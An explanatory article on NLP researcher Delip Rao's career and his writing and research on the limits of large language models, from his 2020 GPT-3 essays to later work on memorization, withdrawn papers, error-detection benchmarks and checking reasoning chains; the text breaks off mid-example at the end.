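# Delip Rao on the limits of large language models

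## Who Delip Rao is and where he writes about AI

Delip Rao is a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania who researches natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. He entered the field in the mid-2000s and spent more than a decade in the technology industry, partly at his own companies, before returning to academic research. Since 2020 he has also written about AI in a newsletter and on X, formerly Twitter.

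Most of that writing is about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Rao started the newsletter in July 2020, when OpenAI had just given a first group of outside users access to its model GPT-3 and social media had filled with demonstrations of it. By then he had been building language software for about fifteen years, much of it for products and paying clients.

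### From Johns Hopkins to Penn

Rao describes his career in OfficeHours' *Delip Rao* profile. After graduate study at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, he moved to Johns Hopkins University in 2006 and worked at its Human Language Technology Center of Excellence until 2011, with two summers as an intern at Google. He earned a master's degree at Johns Hopkins but did not finish his doctorate, which he lists as "ABD" (all but dissertation). His papers from those years, collected on the *Delip Rao* page of the ACL Anthology (the online library of the field's main scholarly association), deal with narrow problems, such as building lists of positive and negative words from a few labelled ones and working out which person or place a name in a document refers to.

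He then went to Twitter, where he worked on spam and impersonation, among other things. O'Reilly's *Delip Rao* (2019), a conference biography, describes him as the first machine learning researcher on Twitter's antispam team. In 2014 he moved to Amazon, where he worked on language understanding for Alexa, its voice assistant. At the end of that year he founded Joostware, which he ran until January 2019. The author note in *Natural Language Processing mit PyTorch* (2019), the German edition of his textbook, describes Joostware as a San Francisco consultancy for machine learning and NLP research. According to the O'Reilly biography, his years there, particularly the work for business clients, shaped his attitude to NLP research meant for real products.

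Rao also helped organize the Fake News Challenge in the same period. Fortis (2017) reports in *The Fake News Challenge Puts AI to the Test* that the research scientist Dean Pomerleau bet his colleagues on Twitter that nobody could build a machine learning tool to flag fake news, and Rao offered to help turn the bet into a contest. The two soon decided that a fully automatic detector was out of reach and chose a smaller task, stance detection, that would save human fact-checkers time. A program had to decide whether a news article agreed with a given headline, disagreed with it, discussed it without taking a side, or was unrelated to it. A fact-checker could then start with sorted articles instead of raw search results. More than 100 teams from 25 countries had signed up by May 2017, and about 50 eventually took part.

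Two years later Rao and Brian McMahan, a former Joostware colleague, published *Natural Language Processing with PyTorch* (2019), a textbook that uses PyTorch, a free programming library for building neural networks. The book is a good record of how people did NLP just before GPT-3. Readers build separate models to judge whether a restaurant review is favourable, guess a nationality from a surname, sort news stories by topic and translate, and they train each model on data prepared for that task alone. In a fundraising statement that Ecosyste.ms' *delip* reproduces, Rao regrets having used a traditional publisher, which he thinks kept the book from many readers, and promises a free course on newer methods. He also calls universities "broken" in the way they prepare students for work.

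From January 2019 to August 2020 Rao was vice president of research at the AI Foundation, where his team worked on both generating and detecting artificial speech, video and text. Since then he has taught as a visiting professor, according to UC Santa Cruz's *NLP Faculty* list, and become a PhD student, according to Penn NLP's *People* page. The University of Pennsylvania lists his advisor as Chris Callison-Burch, with whom he had already written a paper in 2008. The ACL Anthology lists papers by Rao from 2008 to 2011 and then none until 2023, though it covers only one family of conferences and journals, so he may have published elsewhere in between. The newer papers are mostly about checking claims and the reasoning of LLMs. He wrote his best-known essays on GPT-3 during the gap, while he was working in industry.

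### The newsletter and the X account

The newsletter began as Page Street Labs, a name Rao also gave to a company that he says dates from October 2020. Its first long essay, Rao's *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype* (July 2020), sorts the people who were praising and dismissing GPT-3 by how much they knew about it. A second piece on the same theme followed in August and a third, on comparisons between GPT-3 and the human brain, in November. The newsletter's archive page, headed *Or What Happens if Attention (and Transformer) Is All We Need?*, shows that Rao started again 21 months later, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. He began with a recap for new readers, in which he called Page Street Labs an "experiment" from some time ago.

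Sometime after the first essays, he renamed the newsletter *AI Research & Strategy*. The 2020 issues and the later ones are now on one site, which is described as going deep into "the post-LLM era, with intermissions from the past". Substack, which hosts it, shows the same title and description where other writers recommend the newsletter, as on Xiao's *Action-driven Intelligence*. The *AI Research & Strategy* page in Reletter's newsletter directory lists 15 issues and a weekly schedule, but the schedule can't be right, because 15 weekly issues would fill less than four months and Rao's posts span several years. The posts it lists as recent include one on the arrest of a Google engineer over AI trade secrets in March 2024 and one part of a series on the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI. The count is undated, so newer issues may be missing from it.

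This makes the public record uneven. The July 2020 essay is free to read in full, and Rao supplies a citation for it. The archive page gives only a subtitle for each of the other two 2020 issues, and Reletter gives only a line or two for four of the later posts, which is enough to identify a topic but not to reconstruct an argument. Reletter also lists the newsletter as "freemium", meaning Rao may reserve some posts for paying subscribers. On X, where he writes as @deliprao, visitors who are not logged in see little of an account's history, and short posts often depend on the conversation around them. The July 2020 essay, which has a date and a worked-out argument, is much better evidence of what he thinks than a one-line summary or a stray post, but it is more than six years old.

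### How a large language model works

Before an LLM processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are often whole words and often only parts of words. "Language" might be a single token, while a rarer word such as "stancewise" might become "st", "ance" and "wise". Each token has a number, and the model works with these numbers rather than the letters themselves. This is one reason a model can write a decent paragraph and still make mistakes on a task about individual letters, such as spelling a word backwards.

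Training begins with a guessing game. The model receives a stretch of text from the web, books or other sources and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that in fact came next and computes a penalty, usually

loss = −log *p*(correct token)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.25 incurs a loss of about 1.39. At 0.5 the loss falls to 0.69, and at 1 it would be zero. The program then nudges the model's internal numbers, its parameters, in the direction that would have made the loss a little smaller, and goes on to the next stretch of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its training ran over hundreds of billions of tokens. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself contains the answers. Researchers call this stage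 pre-training.

The method is so useful because guessing the next token well takes more than grammar. Continuing "The capital of Australia is" requires a fact, and continuing a half-finished proof requires something that does the job of reasoning. People disagree about how closely this resembles human thought, and Rao devoted one of his 2020 issues to the question.

Until about 2020 the usual way to apply such a model was fine-tuning, in which an engineer takes the pre-trained model and trains it further on labelled examples of one task. Rao's essay describes how OpenAI, starting with GPT-2 in 2019, pushed a different approach, where the user simply writes the task into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. If the prompt contains a few solved examples, this is few-shot learning. If it contains none, only an instruction or a gap to fill, it is zero-shot. Here is a few-shot prompt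 for the task from the Fake News Challenge:

> Headline: Storm closes airport. Article: All flights stopped at noon as the wind rose. Stance: agree
>
> Headline: Mayor bans street parking. Article: The city has no such plan, officials said. Stance: disagree
>
> Headline: Museum buys lost painting. Article: The director denied making any purchase. Stance:

A model that has picked up the pattern continues with "disagree". Its parameters do not change, and the "learning" lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt. In 2017 a team needed a large set of labelled articles and a purpose-built program to attempt the same task. In the essay *scaling hypothesis*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, says this ability to follow directions and learn tasks from a few examples is what set GPT-3 apart from GPT-2.

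After pre-training, developers train today's chatbots further on examples of good answers, human ratings, and problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. As a result, users can usually just ask for what they want without giving examples. The model still produces its answer one token at a time.

Researchers measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring. The Fake News Challenge worked like one. The organizers released training data, held back a second set until June 1, 2017, and ranked the teams on the second set. Holding data back matters because a program can do well on examples it has already seen by memorizing them, and the textbook by Rao and McMahan has a section on splitting data for this reason. This precaution is harder to take with LLMs. If a model was trained on much of the public web, its training data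 may include the test questions and their answers. This problem is known as contamination, and it means a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about LLMs often go wrong because people switch questions without noticing. One person asks what a model can do in a test, another answers with what it does in everyday use, and a third draws a conclusion about machines that do not exist yet. All three are reasonable topics, but they need different evidence.

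If a model solves a new problem under fair conditions, it can solve that problem, even if it later fails. A failure is weaker evidence, because another prompt, a few more examples or permission to work step by step might have produced the right answer. A failed test therefore supports the claim "GPT-3 failed at this when I tried it", but establishing that GPT-3 cannot do the task takes much more work.

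Reliability in use depends on how often a model gives a good answer, and demonstrations can mislead people about that. Suppose a model gives a good answer 30% of the time. If it is run ten times independently, the chance of at least one good answer is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Someone who posts only the best of the ten will nearly always have something impressive to show, while a customer who runs the model once has a 70% chance of being disappointed. Good average scores can also mislead. A stance detector that is right 90% of the time still mislabels 20 of every 200 articles, and the newsroom does not know which 20. Whether that is acceptable depends on who checks the output. Pomerleau and Rao designed their contest around a human fact-checker, who could tolerate errors that would make an automatic censor unusable. Rao returned to the idea of keeping a human in the loop when he wrote about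 GPT-3.

Neither a test score nor a record of use can establish what future systems will be able to do without a further premise about what will change. For example, according to Fortis, the organizers of the Fake News Challenge considered automatic flagging impossible because machines could not pick up nuance in language. That was a fair description of the programs of 2017, but it holds up poorly as a claim about machines in general, since current LLMs handle irony and implication far better than anything that entered the contest. The organizers also named an obstacle that does not depend on the machine's skill and still remains, which is that satire and opinion make no definite claim to be true or false.

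People can also make very different forecasts from the same model. Gwern cared more about what would follow GPT-3 than about what it could do. He emphasized that it was cheap by the standards of government and military budgets, and that developers could make its successors much larger and better designed. Rao, writing about the same system, expected a wave of new products within a few years and thought that scientific progress would remove many of the limits people were complaining about, including speed and cost. But he also called it an overreach to treat the models of the day as autonomous. The two could agree on every test result and still make different forecasts, because Gwern was asking where larger models would lead, while Rao was mostly asking what people could build with this one.

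## The 2020 essays on GPT-3, hype and the human brain

When demonstrations of GPT-3 went viral on Twitter in July 2020, many researchers, including Rao, told people to calm down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that the hype was "way too much". Soon afterwards, Rao published "GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype", which partly reconsiders the use of the word "hype". The word implies that something gets more attention than it deserves. Rao thought this was untrue of GPT-3, though he found some of the talk about it clueless or irresponsible.

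### Who is worth listening to

Rao sorts the people talking about GPT-3 along two axes. One is how much direct experience or knowledge they have of the technology, and the other runs from +hype, talk that amplifies the technology, to -hype, which for him ranges from casual hedging to viciousness. He doesn't think "downplaying" is a good opposite of hype, because a dismissive post on a social network still spreads the topic to the poster's followers.

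Crossing the axes gives four quadrants, which Rao fills as follows.

| Quadrant | Who is in it | What Rao makes of them |
|---|---|---|
| A: more knowledge, +hype | People who created the technology | Worth attention if they are reputable researchers, but check with others; distrust press offices |
| | People who see applications | Their demonstrations are real evidence, though cherry-picked |
| | People who hope it will unblock their own work | Hard to spot unless you know that work |
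| | People who "see the light" before there is much evidence | Few, and important to hear |
| B: less knowledge, +hype | Investors | Some signal, after a large discount |
| | People who can suddenly build something for the first time | Possible customers, who reveal little about the limits |
| | People showing off their early access | Not much signal |
| | Futurists | Not much signal |
| C: less knowledge, -hype | Cynics, contrarians and negative campaigners | Ignore |
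| | People who retweet out of allegiance | Ignore |
| D: more knowledge, -hype | Survivors of earlier false alarms | Hard to ignore, because they know the subject |
| | People "shackled" by their previous work | Liable to miss what is new |
| | People for whom it is too slow or expensive | Right about today, but no help in judging the technology |

He puts engagement seekers, who praise or attack whatever is in the news, at the outer edges and warns readers about them. People who are cautious or undecided occupy a narrow band in the middle. He doesn't expect to learn much from them because they say little.

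Most of these weights make sense if you ask whether the person would have reacted differently to a worse model. A futurist is excited by any scientific progress and a contrarian dismisses all of it, so neither reaction tells you much about GPT-3. Investors are a mixed case. Rao thinks many of them are driven by social proof and the fear of missing out. Their large followings also make their excitement look bigger than it is, so he suggests adjusting for follower counts.

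The scheme works less well for the people he most wants readers to hear. His examples of those who "see the light" are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who believed in neural networks long before computers were fast enough to prove them right. But they are well known because they turned out to be right. Rao partly admits this problem when he says the field is full of undiscovered Hintons. In July 2020 a reader had no way to tell an undiscovered Hinton from an enthusiast with a bad idea.

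Quadrant D has a similar gap. Its three groups are sceptical because of past disappointment, old habits or a budget, reasons that have little to do with GPT-3's merits. It has no group for people who tested the model carefully and found it lacking. Yet Rao recommends a review of the system's limitations by Max Woolf, probably *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API*, and Woolf doesn't fit any of the three groups. Rao is also slightly hard to place on his own first axis. He knew the field well, but he had not applied for access to GPT-3, so that OpenAI's terms of use would not bind him. He judged the model from the published paper and from what other people showed.

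### The case against dismissing GPT-3

Rao finds quadrant D the most interesting, and he once belonged there himself. In 2012 a deep learning program won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. Many researchers saw the win as ordinary incremental progress. "I was one of them", he writes, and he says he did not correct course until 2013 or 2014. He also cites the computer scientist Eugene Charniak, who made a similar admission in the preface to his book on deep learning.

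In 2020 Rao thought some people were making the same mistake about GPT-3 when they dismissed it as "just another language model". He suggests that OpenAI may have encouraged them by writing that it had used the same model and architecture as for GPT-2. Rao answered that few-shot learning had improved so much that the change looked like a difference in kind.

Rao's ImageNet story, about a breakthrough he underrated, can't settle on its own whether GPT-3 was another, because the false alarm survivors remember breakthroughs that never came. The test results are better evidence. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI compared models of different sizes on arithmetic. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time and scored less than 10% on anything harder. The full 175-billion-parameter model scored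 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition. OpenAI also searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found only 17, so memorized answers could explain very little of the score. A researcher who had dismissed GPT-3 as a bigger GPT-2 would not have expected such a jump.

### Demonstrations and human checking

Rao was just as firm with the enthusiasts. As far as he could tell, most of the early videos came from alumni of Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, and each one effectively advertised GPT-3. The videos did not show the system's real speed, and their makers had cherry-picked the results to varying degrees. He therefore advised treating a video as an upper bound on what the technology of the day could do, and said that this bound was still a long way off.

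This is good advice for someone thinking of buying a product, but it goes too far as a statement about the model, because a better prompt might produce better output than the best one person got. GPT-3 also didn't always need cherry-picking to look good. OpenAI had it write news articles of about 200 words to go with 25 real headlines, and a program chose the outputs to prevent human cherry-picking. About 80 Americans then tried to tell these articles from human ones. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model. But it is easier for an article to pass for human than to be correct, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists factual errors among the signs that could give an article away.

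Because GPT-3's writing could be fluent but wrong, Rao thought it was most useful with a human in the loop. He thought it "just as silly" to refuse such models because they make errors as to treat them as autonomous. His example is a business that labels data. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts messages in a language with few labelled examples. GPT-3 proposes a label for each message, a person corrects the mistakes, and the company trains a small conventional model on the result. This takes some of the checker's time, but most of GPT-3's errors never reach a customer.

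### Reversing a string

To show that few-shot learning is not universal, Rao writes in the essay that GPT-3 can fail to learn to reverse a string "even after seeing 10,000 examples". GPT-3 did fail at this task, but the figure of 10,000 is wrong.

OpenAI gave GPT-3 words spelled backwards, such as "stcejbo", and asked for the original, in this case "objects". According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the model got 0.09% of them right with no examples in the prompt, 0.48% with one example and 0.44% with 100. Rao gives no source for his figure of 10,000 examples, and he probably mistook the size of the test for the number of examples shown. The test used the 10,000 most frequent English words of five to fourteen letters, and TensorFlow's dataset catalogue also lists it as having 10,000 items. A prompt could not have held that many examples, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens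 at a time.

So GPT-3 had far less chance to learn the task than Rao's sentence suggests. But his broader point still holds, because the extra examples made no difference. The model recovered about 48 of the 10,000 words with one example and about 44 with 100, a gap small enough to be chance. On a similar task, unscrambling words whose letters had been moved round in a cycle ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), its score rose from 21.7% with one example to 37.9% in the few-shot setting. GPT-3 also outscored the average applicant on analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by 65.2% to 57%, and a person who could do that would have no trouble spelling a word backwards.

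Tokens explain much of this, because GPT-3 worked with token numbers, not letters. Suppose the software cuts "stcejbo" into "st", "ce" and "jbo". A person can read the seven letters from right to left, but the model has to have learned from other text how each token is spelled, then reverse each one to get "ts", "ec" and "obj", put these in the opposite order, and produce the token or tokens for "objects".

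If tokens are the obstacle, spelling the word out should help, and there is some evidence that it does. Another of OpenAI's tasks put a random space or punctuation mark between all the letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", which should force the software to cut the word into much smaller pieces. GPT-3 recovered 67.2% of those words, although they were also easier because their letters were already in the right order. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) tested a later version of GPT-3 on reversing words, both written normally and with hyphens between the letters. In the comments on *GPT-3 and concept extrapolation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one user recalls training GPT-3 on words laid out roughly as "1 W 2 O 3 R 4 D 5 S" and says it then "picked up the pattern right away". An attempt to get similar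 results on a whole sentence by prompting alone only partly worked.

Gwern, who spent a week experimenting with the model for *GPT-3*, likewise concluded that the token encoding damaged its performance on a variety of tasks for no good reason. The reversal test is therefore poor evidence about GPT-3's ability to follow a rule, since it mostly measures how well the model has learned the spelling of its tokens. By 2023 the obstacle was much smaller, at least for the related task of reading scrambled text, which *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could do almost perfectly.

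### GPT-3 and the brain

Much less is public about the other two essays of 2020. According to the Page Street Labs archive, the August essay uses a recent viral post about GPT-3 as its example, but the summary does not identify the post. The November essay is about why comparing models like GPT-3 with the human brain or human intelligence is "flawed in a unique way". That one line gives no reasons, and the objections that follow come from other sources.

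The usual comparison at the time counted connections. The podcaster Lex Fridman worked through it in a short video, *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters:

100 trillion ÷ 175 billion ≈ 571

If training GPT-3 cost $4.6 million and the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would have cost about $2.6 billion in 2020. Fridman then assumed that training efficiency would keep doubling every 16 months. Nine doublings by 2032 would cut the cost to about $5 million.

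The first problem is that the ratio of 571 is uncertain. Fridman notes that the brain may have as many as 1,000 trillion synapses, which would raise the ratio to about 5,700. He also says that synapses are only a loose inspiration for parameters and that a network might have to be much larger than the brain to match it. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed while the model is in use, whereas a synapse is living tissue that changes with activity. Nobody knows how many parameters it would take to stand in for one synapse.

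The count also covers the whole brain. About 70 billion of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and only 16 billion are in the cerebrum, according to *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022). It argues that such totals are not directly comparable with a model's size until models do everything that animals do. GPT-3 only handled text. Neuron counts don't translate directly into synapse counts, but they show how much the total depends on which parts of the brain one counts.

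Then there is training. The projected cost of $2.6 billion assumes that the larger model would learn from the same amount of text as GPT-3. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, and for GPT-3, which trained on about 300 billion tokens, it gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

which is very close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23. If the amount of text grew in step with the model, the cost would rise by 571 × 571, or about 327,000 times, to some $1.5 trillion. The brain, meanwhile, gets by on far less language. At 0.7 words per token, GPT-3's training text came to about 210 billion words, and a person who heard 20,000 words a day would need nearly 29,000 years to get through it.

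Even a perfect count would leave out how the two systems work. *Lost in Translation* (2024) uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Counting synapses and parameters compares parts, and noticing that GPT-3 writes like a person compares outputs, so neither reveals the procedure. A pocket calculator and a child who has memorized the times tables will both answer 56 to 7 × 8, but we can't infer from this that they do the same thing inside. The ratio therefore can't support the conclusion that a model 571 times larger would think like a person, or that GPT-3 was too small to do anything intelligent.

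### How his predictions turned out

Most of the forecasts in the July essay are about the technology, and those have held up well. Rao thought that reproducing GPT-3 required only money and talent, and that large laboratories such as Google's and Facebook's could supply both. He overstated how open the training data were, since OpenAI never released some of the text collections it had used. But in May 2022 Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, released OPT-175B, a model of the same size built to match GPT-3. By the following year several models were openly available, and *Unnatural Error Correction* includes results for Meta's Llama 2 and for MPT-30b.

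He also expected the cost of training GPT-3, which he put at $10 million to $15 million, to fall significantly within a year. This forecast is harder to assess, partly because the starting cost is uncertain. Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, estimated $4.6 million using the lowest market rate for computation at the time, and Rao does not explain what his larger figure includes. The efficiency trend that Fridman used would by itself cut the cost by about 40% in twelve months, so the forecast was reasonable. Developers also found cheaper ways to achieve similar abilities, though Rao's forecast was about the cost of training GPT-3 itself. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* describes an openly released model, trained further on a large collection of tasks written as prompts, that often beat models up to 16 times its size on tasks it had not seen.

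Rao predicted that few-shot learning would spread to images, video and speech "in the early part of this decade", and for images and video it did. In April 2022 DeepMind presented Flamingo, a model that could caption a new picture or video clip, or answer a question about it, after being given a few examples in its prompt. Rao was also right that self-supervision, training in which the answers come from the data itself, would change the whole field.

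He did worse at predicting what people would keep doing. When someone called GPT-3 the next Bitcoin in terms of value creation, Rao found the claim absurd and offered to bet that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, would be "alive and teeming" with human coders for several years. He set no end date and didn't define "teeming". The site was still busy two years later, but the number of new questions fell steeply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, as programmers began asking chatbots instead. On a generous reading he would have won the bet, but he underestimated how soon the technology would draw people away.

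In the same passage, Rao recalls earlier excitement about generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for producing images. People had thought GANs would replace artists, or at least flood the market with computer-generated art, and Rao wrote that he would not hold his breath. The flood began about two years later, when programs such as Stable Diffusion, which used a newer method, let anyone make a picture by describing it.

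## Writings and research on evaluation and errors, 2022 to 2026

Rao's 2020 essays were mostly about how people talk about language models. After restarting his newsletter in August 2022, he moved towards the more technical question of how to tell when a text or a piece of reasoning is wrong. Some of this work is in the newsletter, but most of the evidence is in research papers he wrote with others at Penn and elsewhere.

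### The later essays

The Page Street Labs archive lists one essay, apparently later than the August 2022 recap, about what happens if attention and the transformer are "all we need". The phrase plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs. Attention lets a model use one piece of text to interpret another, for example by connecting "it" with "trophy" in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big". In 2020 Rao called the paper's title somewhat prescient. He explained that attention lets a model relate parts of its input without a designer specifying the relations, but requires a lot of computing. If one design is enough, there is much less need for the separate models that readers of his textbook build for each task.

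Another essay discusses why anyone would speak of a "post-LLM era" and whether we are in one. The newsletter's tagline describes that era as its main subject, so Rao presumably thinks it has begun. If so, he probably means the time since LLMs arrived, not the time after something replaces them.

According to the summary on Reletter, Rao also compared academic AI Twitter to two films with overlapping plots, the first about AI against people and the second about "Human-on-Human violence". The joke separates disputes about what AI will do to people from researchers' fights with each other. His 2020 typology of hype had treated both as parts of one conversation.

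### Memorized articles and invented references

After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, Rao wrote a series of what he called technical deep dives into the case. The second part probably dates from the first weeks of 2024, because Reletter lists it just below his post on the March 2024 arrest of a Google engineer. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe and colleagues, 2024) describes the newspaper's two complaints, that OpenAI copied its articles to train GPT-4 and that GPT-4 memorized articles and can display them to users.

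Memorization follows from the way models learn. Suppose a model gives each token of an unfamiliar article a probability of 0.25. Its chance of writing a particular run of 100 tokens from the article is 0.25^100, or about 6 × 10^−61. If training on many copies of the article raises each probability to 0.99, the chance becomes 0.99^100, or about 37%. Coincidence is therefore not a serious explanation when a model reproduces a long passage word for word. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, writes of such copying that "to deny this happens is to deny science". He describes running GPT-2 with no meaningful input and getting text that appears verbatim in its training data.

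Showing that a model has *not* memorized something is much harder than showing that it has. Freeman and colleagues found that both GPT and Claude models use refusals, so a model may decline to recite an article that it could reproduce. A successful extraction doesn't show how often ordinary users get copied text. The court has yet to settle what this means in law. In September 2026 the *Times*, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked the judge for a ruling ahead of a possible trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

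Benchmark contamination is the same process with test questions in place of news articles. Developers can search the training data for a question's exact wording and delete any matches, but this search will miss paraphrases, which may help the model nearly as much.

Models also invent things, including references to papers that don't exist, and some of these references have got past peer review. Fortune (2026) reported fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had accepted in 2025. Edward Tian, whose company found them, said that another conference, ICLR, had hired the company to check future submissions. The librarian Aaron Tay writes that arXiv, where many scientists post their papers, may ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check text from an LLM, and that an invented reference counts as such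 evidence.

An invented reference is an unusually easy mistake to prove, because anyone can look for the paper. Tay points to the subtler problem of real papers cited for claims they do not support, which someone can catch only by reading and understanding the paper.

### Why scientists withdraw papers

Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) built WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv, with the comments explaining why. They intended it to help developers keep withdrawn papers out of AI systems that look up scientific literature, and to let researchers use the papers with acknowledged errors to test error-detection programs.

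With arXiv's help, the team collected all 16,460 withdrawal entries up to September 19, 2024, including different versions of the same paper, and extracted 16,395 comments. A program converted each comment into numbers that represent its meaning and sorted the comments into 100 clusters. The researchers read through the clusters and settled on ten reasons for withdrawal. They then gave GPT-4 each comment and the list of reasons, with no solved examples, and had it choose one reason.

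This is close to the labelling business that Rao had proposed in 2020, except that people checked a sample of the labels instead of all of them. The team labelled 1,620 comments by hand and compared the results using the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the model's labels of one kind are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

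GPT-4 averaged 0.96 out of 1. It recognized critical errors almost perfectly but scored only 0.75 on papers that their authors had withdrawn as "not novel". The team thinks it confused these with papers that a later publication had absorbed, since the withdrawal comments in both cases refer to another paper.

Critical errors were the most common reason, with 6,018 cases. Rao and colleagues put this at about 40% of the total, though it is closer to 37% of the comments they extracted. Another 3,143 papers were incomplete, and 2,843 had become part of another publication. Plagiarism accounted for only 136. Before releasing the data, the team removed comments that gave personal reasons, after finding remarks such as "I am ashamed to have written this paper".

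Authors withdrew 8.0% of papers in differential geometry and 4.7% in combinatorics, but only 1.3% in machine learning. Rao and colleagues see this as a sign of systematic difficulty in validating mathematics. But mathematicians may have a clearer reason to withdraw, since a gap in a proof can invalidate the theorem, while a machine learning paper with one bad experiment may still be useful. WithdrarXiv contains only errors that somebody noticed and acted on, so a low rate could mean that researchers in a field make few mistakes or that they rarely acknowledge them.

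### Testing models on known mistakes

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used WithdrarXiv for the second of its intended purposes, combining it with reports from PubPeer, a website where readers criticize published papers, to make a benchmark called SPOT. They kept only errors that a paper's authors had acknowledged and that a reader could find in the paper. They used only papers from 2024 onwards to reduce the risk of contamination. This left 83 papers containing 91 errors, out of about 27,000 candidate reports. Of the errors, 37 were in equations or proofs and 27 were duplicated figures.

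Each model received a whole paper, averaging about 12,900 tokens and 18 images, and had to list every error and its location. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. It found about 19 of the 91 errors, and the scoring counted its other reports, roughly 300, as false. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with a recall of 10.1%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick found less than 1% of the errors.

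The precision figures may be slightly too low, because a real error that a paper's authors had never acknowledged counted as a false alarm. Son and colleagues think such cases are highly unlikely, after reviewing some of the output with experts in mathematics and materials science.

The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, whereas the usually weaker GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. Across all the errors, o3 found 18.4% on a single attempt and 37.8% in four. If every error had been equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have found 1 − 0.816^4, or about 56%, so o3 must have found some errors easily and others hardly ever.

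All ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, particularly in mathematics. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current models. Rerunning SPOT now would also raise a new problem, because a recent model may have been trained on the authors' admissions, which are public.

Training on text about a mistake doesn't guarantee that a model can recall it, however. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without internet access on 161 prominent articles that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. From the title and abstract, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 identified 19. All three identified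 the same 14 articles, where chance would have produced fewer than one, so they had learned something about these cases. But their explanations were usually wrong.

The prompt's wording may have caused the test to underestimate the models' knowledge. The prompt asked for an answer about the article "from its title and abstract", and many responses said that the supplied text gave no sign of a retraction. Prompting the models to recall information about the article might have worked better. A chatbot with web search could look up whether the article had been retracted.

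The models rarely made the opposite mistake. They wrongly called an article retracted in 55 of about 49,000 clear answers about full texts, although in at least one case the model made up a detailed retraction notice. Thelwall then told them to report only "clear errors" in research methods and to leave out anything they were unsure of. Gemma reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal tested. When Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand, only two of the reported errors looked both serious and plausible, and even those were too complex to be sure about. Flagging nearly every article gives high recall but doesn't help anyone decide which papers to read again.

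### One false step in a chain of reasoning

Rao also co-wrote *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025), a paper with Weiqiu You, Anton Xue and others about mistakes in a model's own reasoning. LLMs often work through a problem in steps, and a false step can spoil every later one that relies on it. The usual check is to have another LLM read the whole chain and judge each step, but a later step may look correct because it follows from the false one.

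In the paper's method, ARES, a score near 1 means that a step is sound. One of the paper's examples uses made-up symbols, with rules that include VD → H3, H3 → AZ and SG → C6. The chain has correctly reached VD, but no rule leads from AZ to SG.

| Step | Is it sound? | Judge that reads the whole chain | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive H3 from VD | Yes | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Derive AZ from H3 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.82 |
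| Derive SG from AZ | No, the rule does not exist | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Derive C6 from SG | No, nothing has established SG | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The judge catches the invented rule but then accepts the step that depends on it. ARES avoids this by going through the chain in order. At each step, an LLM estimates the probability that the new claim follows from the claims kept so far, and ARES randomly keeps or drops the claim according to that probability. It repeats the process many times and averages the estimates for each step.

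Suppose the LLM had been less certain and had given the false step a probability of 0.1. ARES would then keep SG in about one run out of ten. The last step follows if SG is there and doesn't if it is missing, so its score would be

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

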